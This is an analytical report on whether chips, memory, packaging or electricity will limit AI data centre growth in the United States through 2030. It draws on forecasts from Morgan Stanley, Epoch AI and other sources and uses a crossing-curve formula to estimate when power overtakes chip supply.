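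AI companies previously got more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but their growing share leaves fewer to take, as it does with electrical equipment. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. On those figures, taking every remaining wafer would raise AI chip output by about two-thirds in 2026 but only 16% in 2027.

They also estimated that if TSMC gave accelerators a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, the wafers would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging. At 5.6 kW each, those GPUs would need 3.9 GW of facility power, or 13 sites the size of the example site, so relieving the wafer shortage would use a lot of power.

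Memory was also scarce. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that the three main manufacturers favour high-bandwidth memory. But Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable, so accelerator makers would probably have to pay more to get extra high-bandwidth memory made.

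Rents and hardware prices also suggested a chip shortage. CNAS cites an index showing that the rent for an Nvidia B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to $5.04 in mid-March. Memory prices were rising too, and TSMC had reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. A shortage of data halls would explain the higher rents but not the rejected requests. CNAS wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a shortage at home supports its argument, but OpenAI and Broadcom executives also named chips or memory as the constraint that spring.

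### The return of the power warnings

Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centre developers would be about 32 GW short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to a Reuters report of 5 October 2026 cited by Antipov (2026) in *Кремния достаточно, мегаватт не хватает. ИИ создаёт необычный кризис поставок*. Bryant cites a shortfall of about a third, which appears to be the same estimate, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

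The 32 GW is what remains after developers build their own supplies. The bank's central case includes about 19 GW from on-site gas turbines and engines and 6 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells, according to 李's article *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

At 3 kW a chip, 32 GW would run 10.7 million accelerators. Morgan Stanley expects customers who lack power to delay or cancel orders, and isn't predicting that this many chips will sit in warehouses. It sees the greatest risk for makers of memory, optical parts and power components. It doesn't expect the shortage to threaten Nvidia's or Broadcom's forecasts for 2027, partly because both companies know where their chips will go.

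李 reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Broadcom's Hock Tan have both recently said power is harder to arrange than chips or memory. Nvidia also warns in its latest financial filing that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. Companies list many risks in such filings, so its financial commitments are more informative. 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to help SoftBank's SB Energy build data centres. SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 GW but no data centre in operation.

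Nvidia is also paying to expand chip production. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the company's deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other inputs, with the new capacity due in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia would have little reason to make these deals if it were sure that power would limit its sales for years, so it seems to expect a shortage of both chips and places to put them.

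### Why the limit moves

A shortage makes an input more profitable to supply, so companies invest in producing more of it. The new supply arrives after a delay that depends on the input, and by then another input may be in short supply.

| Input | Quickest relief | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Send work to other packaging firms | About two years in the last shortage |
| Advanced wafers | Outbid phone makers | 2–4 years for a new plant |
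| High-bandwidth memory | Use wafers meant for ordinary DRAM | Several years for a new plant |
| Data halls | Convert a site such as a bitcoin mine | About 2 years |
| On-site power | Rent turbines | 18–24 months to receive small turbines |
| Grid power | Accept interruptible service | 4–5 years |

Much of the chip shortage of 2026 goes back to decisions made in 2023. ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom, but TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new plants and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS. Memory makers were losing money, having expanded after the pandemic to fill orders that were partly duplicates. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three, so the survivors have good reason to fear overbuilding.

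A forecaster can use today's investment to predict supply two to four years ahead. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, so much of the resulting capacity will arrive between 2027 and 2029.

Shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since any extra capacity would sit idle. Expensive memory raises phone prices, so people buy fewer phones, which frees some N3 wafers for accelerators. Because of these links, the supplies of different inputs tend to be enough for similar numbers of accelerators, so easing one shortage usually allows only a small increase before another input runs short.

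### How earlier forecasts did

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that transformers would run short after chips, and electricity after transformers. He got the order roughly right, but the transformer shortage was easy to predict because average waits had already more than doubled since 2021. Electricity did become the industry's main complaint in 2025. He didn't predict that chips would run short again, so a buyer who relied on his forecast in 2026 would have been surprised by the wafer and memory shortages.

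Musk claimed in early 2026 that chip production would exceed the power available to run the chips, but he was also asking chipmakers to build more factories. On 6 January he said, "We've got two choices: Hit the chip wall or make a fab." Both positions can hold if his companies were better at finding power than their rivals, or if he was thinking about different years.

The claim looked wrong in the first half of 2026, because chips were the tighter limit for most buyers. It looked better by October, when Morgan Stanley's analysts reportedly wrote that the industry was making more semiconductors than it had places to put them. Amazon's stored racks also support the claim, but it is only partly confirmed because nobody publishes a count of chips waiting for power.

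In 2024, Epoch AI made a more careful forecast in a report on whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, "followed by the capacity to manufacture enough chips".

Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. An H100 needed about 1.7 kW, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site, and Epoch AI expected hardware to become four times as efficient, so those chips would need about 42 GW. Its central estimate of the power available for one training run spread over many sites was 8 GW, about a fifth of that, which made power a tighter limit than chip supply.

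But the ranges were wide enough that chips could easily have become the limit before power did. The low estimate for chips, 20 million H100-equivalents, would need 8.5 GW, while the high estimate for power was 45 GW.

Events since then fit the ranking, as complaints were more often about power in 2024 and 2025 and about chips in early 2026. The forecast was about 2030, though, so it's too early to call the ranking correct. The forecast also greatly underestimated the amount of power. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, based largely on how fast utilities and analysts expected data centres to grow. SemiAnalysis forecast over 28 GW for 2026 and considers that accurate, which would put growth about four years ahead of Epoch AI's projection. Utilities' plans were a poor guide partly because AI companies began generating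 their own power.

### Finding where two curves cross

To forecast the next change, a forecaster can convert each input to the same unit, estimate how much of it exists now and how fast it is growing, and find when the faster-growing one overtakes the other. If A is now the smaller and is growing faster, the formula is:

**years until crossing = ln(B now ÷ A now) ÷ ln(yearly growth of A ÷ yearly growth of B)**

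Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and power for 150,000. Its chips double each year while its powered capacity grows by 60%, a factor of 1.6. The number of chips overtakes powered capacity after ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) = 1.8 years, and power is then the limit. If powered capacity grows by 80% a year instead, this takes 3.8 years. A fairly small error in a growth rate can therefore move the date by years, especially when the two rates are close.

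The largest AI data centres are growing faster in computing capacity than in power, so a forecast of their growth depends on which is measured. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3, a year. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, which is a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3, a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.43, so computing capacity per watt rises by about 43% a year. This is close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for leading AI chips.

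The agreement is partly built in, because Epoch AI often estimates a site's computing capacity from its power and chip type. Over two years at these rates, computing capacity grows 10.8-fold and power 5.3-fold. More efficient chips account for the whole difference, so comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that power had fallen behind by half.

### Chips and power in the United States

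Morgan Stanley's figures are detailed enough to estimate a crossing. If the 32 GW shortfall is 34% of what developers need, they need about 94 GW of new power from 2026 to 2028 and will get 62 GW. 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026) reports that the bank expects developers to need 160 GW from 2026 to 2029 and fall 77 GW short, which leaves a supply of 83 GW.

Both sets of figures imply about 21 GW of new supply a year. Needs grow much faster, with 66 GW of the 160 GW coming in 2029 alone. If the yearly need grows at a steady rate, it must grow by about 49% a year.

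| Year | New power needed | New power supplied | Total shortfall since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 21 GW | None |
| 2027 | 30 GW | 21 GW | 8 GW |
| 2028 | 44 GW | 21 GW | 32 GW |
| 2029 | 66 GW | 21 GW | 77 GW |

On these figures, chips overtake powered capacity early in 2027. The split between years is an inference that assumes chips and power were in balance at the end of 2025. The next table shows how much this date changes if the estimates are wrong.

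| Assumption | Crossing | Shortfall at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's figures | Early 2027 | 32 GW |
| Chips need 20% less power | Early 2028 | 13 GW |
| Developers get 25% more power | Early 2028 | 16 GW |
| Both of these | Early 2029 | None |
| Chips need 20% more and developers get 20% less | Already in 2026 | 63 GW |

The figures for 2029 are the weakest, because the 77 GW shortfall assumes no supply beyond existing grid capacity and generating equipment that developers have already bought, and they still have time to order small turbines for that year. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) gives a slightly smaller shortfall of 72 GW. The 32 GW shortfall for 2028 could grow. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of planned American capacity might slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley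 Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). If the 32 GW doesn't already allow for this delay, the shortfall would be 37 GW.

The power needed also depends on how many chips manufacturers can make. Wei of TSMC said in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027, and Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to remain in short supply for two years. If the shortage keeps chip sales 20% below the bank's forecast, the crossing moves to early 2028.

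Power and buildings will most likely become a more common limit than chips in the United States during 2027, though 2028 is also realistic. Companies will reach this point at different times. Amazon already seems to have more racks than places to run them, while a company with spare data center space could still be waiting for chips in 2028.

### Projections for 2030

Published projections for 2030 look very different, mostly because they count different things.

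Morgan Stanley expects the IT capacity of the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to grow from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%, as EconoTimes reports.

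| Projection | Figure for 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 316 GW | IT capacity of all data centres worldwide |
| Berkeley Lab | 11.8% of US electricity | Energy used by all US data centres |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 90 GW, of which 30 GW for AI | Capacity of US data centres |
| Ostrovsky | 100 GW | Power that US AI data centres could need if trends continue |

Comparing the Berkeley Lab figure with the others requires converting it to grid connection capacity. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, and 11.8% of that is 56 GW. Data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, so they would need about 113 GW of connections, with a range of 91 to 146 GW. These figures would be somewhat higher if the country generated more electricity by 2030.

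Morgan Stanley's estimate of supply falls within the Berkeley Lab range. North America had about 48 GW of data centre IT capacity at the end of 2024, and adding the bank's 83 GW gives 131 GW by the end of 2029, before counting anything built in 2025. Adding the 160 GW that developers need instead gives 208 GW, far above the range. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing what companies want with what they will probably be able to build.

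Morgan Stanley forecasts that the world's data centre capacity will grow from 136 to 316 GW, or by 45 GW a year. It expects the United States to have 55% of the world's computing capacity, down from an earlier forecast of 60%. If the United States gets the same share of new data centres, it will add about 25 GW a year, not far from the 21 GW implied by the shortfall estimates.

Forecasters also disagree about what will be scarce in 2030. The research firm Gartner thinks the limit may be power instead of silicon, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). The chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory and power could both be scarce then, because companies match their orders for each to how much of the other they can get. A forecast for 2030 should therefore focus more on giving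 a range for the number of running chips than on naming the limit.

### What would change the ranking

A fall in demand would leave both chips and power unused for a while. Companies can cancel chip orders much faster than utilities can stop building a substation, so power would probably catch up during the slump. Chipmakers would also cut investment, as memory makers did in 2023. When demand recovered, chips would be more likely than power to run short. The forecast of a power shortage therefore depends heavily on the five largest American technology companies continuing to spend. Morgan Stanley expects their capital spending to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2028.

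New wafer plants would make power scarce sooner, because every extra chip needs power to run. TSMC's second Arizona factory and the suppliers that Nvidia is funding should add capacity from 2027, about when the power shortage begins in Morgan Stanley's figures. A delay at these plants would postpone the shortage without increasing the number of chips in use.

Faster grid connections would instead delay the crossing. Getting 25% more power a year, or about 5 GW, would move it from early 2027 to early 2028. A shortage of skilled labour could prevent that even if regulators approve connections faster. According to 李, CSIS estimates that the country needs more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030, and that the current workforce can add only 10 to 20 GW of gas power a year.

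More efficient chips may not reduce the industry's need for power, because chipmakers sell as many chips as their wafers and memory allow, and newer chips draw more power each. A Rubin GPU draws 2.3 kW, nearly twice the 1.2 kW of a GB200. If TSMC's wafers are the limit, the switch to Rubin could increase both the industry's computing and its need for power. Greater efficiency would slow the growth in power use if buyers wanted a fixed amount of computing each year. For example, if computing grows 3.3 times a year, the power needed grows about 2.3 times when computing per watt rises 40% a year, but only 1.65 times when it doubles.
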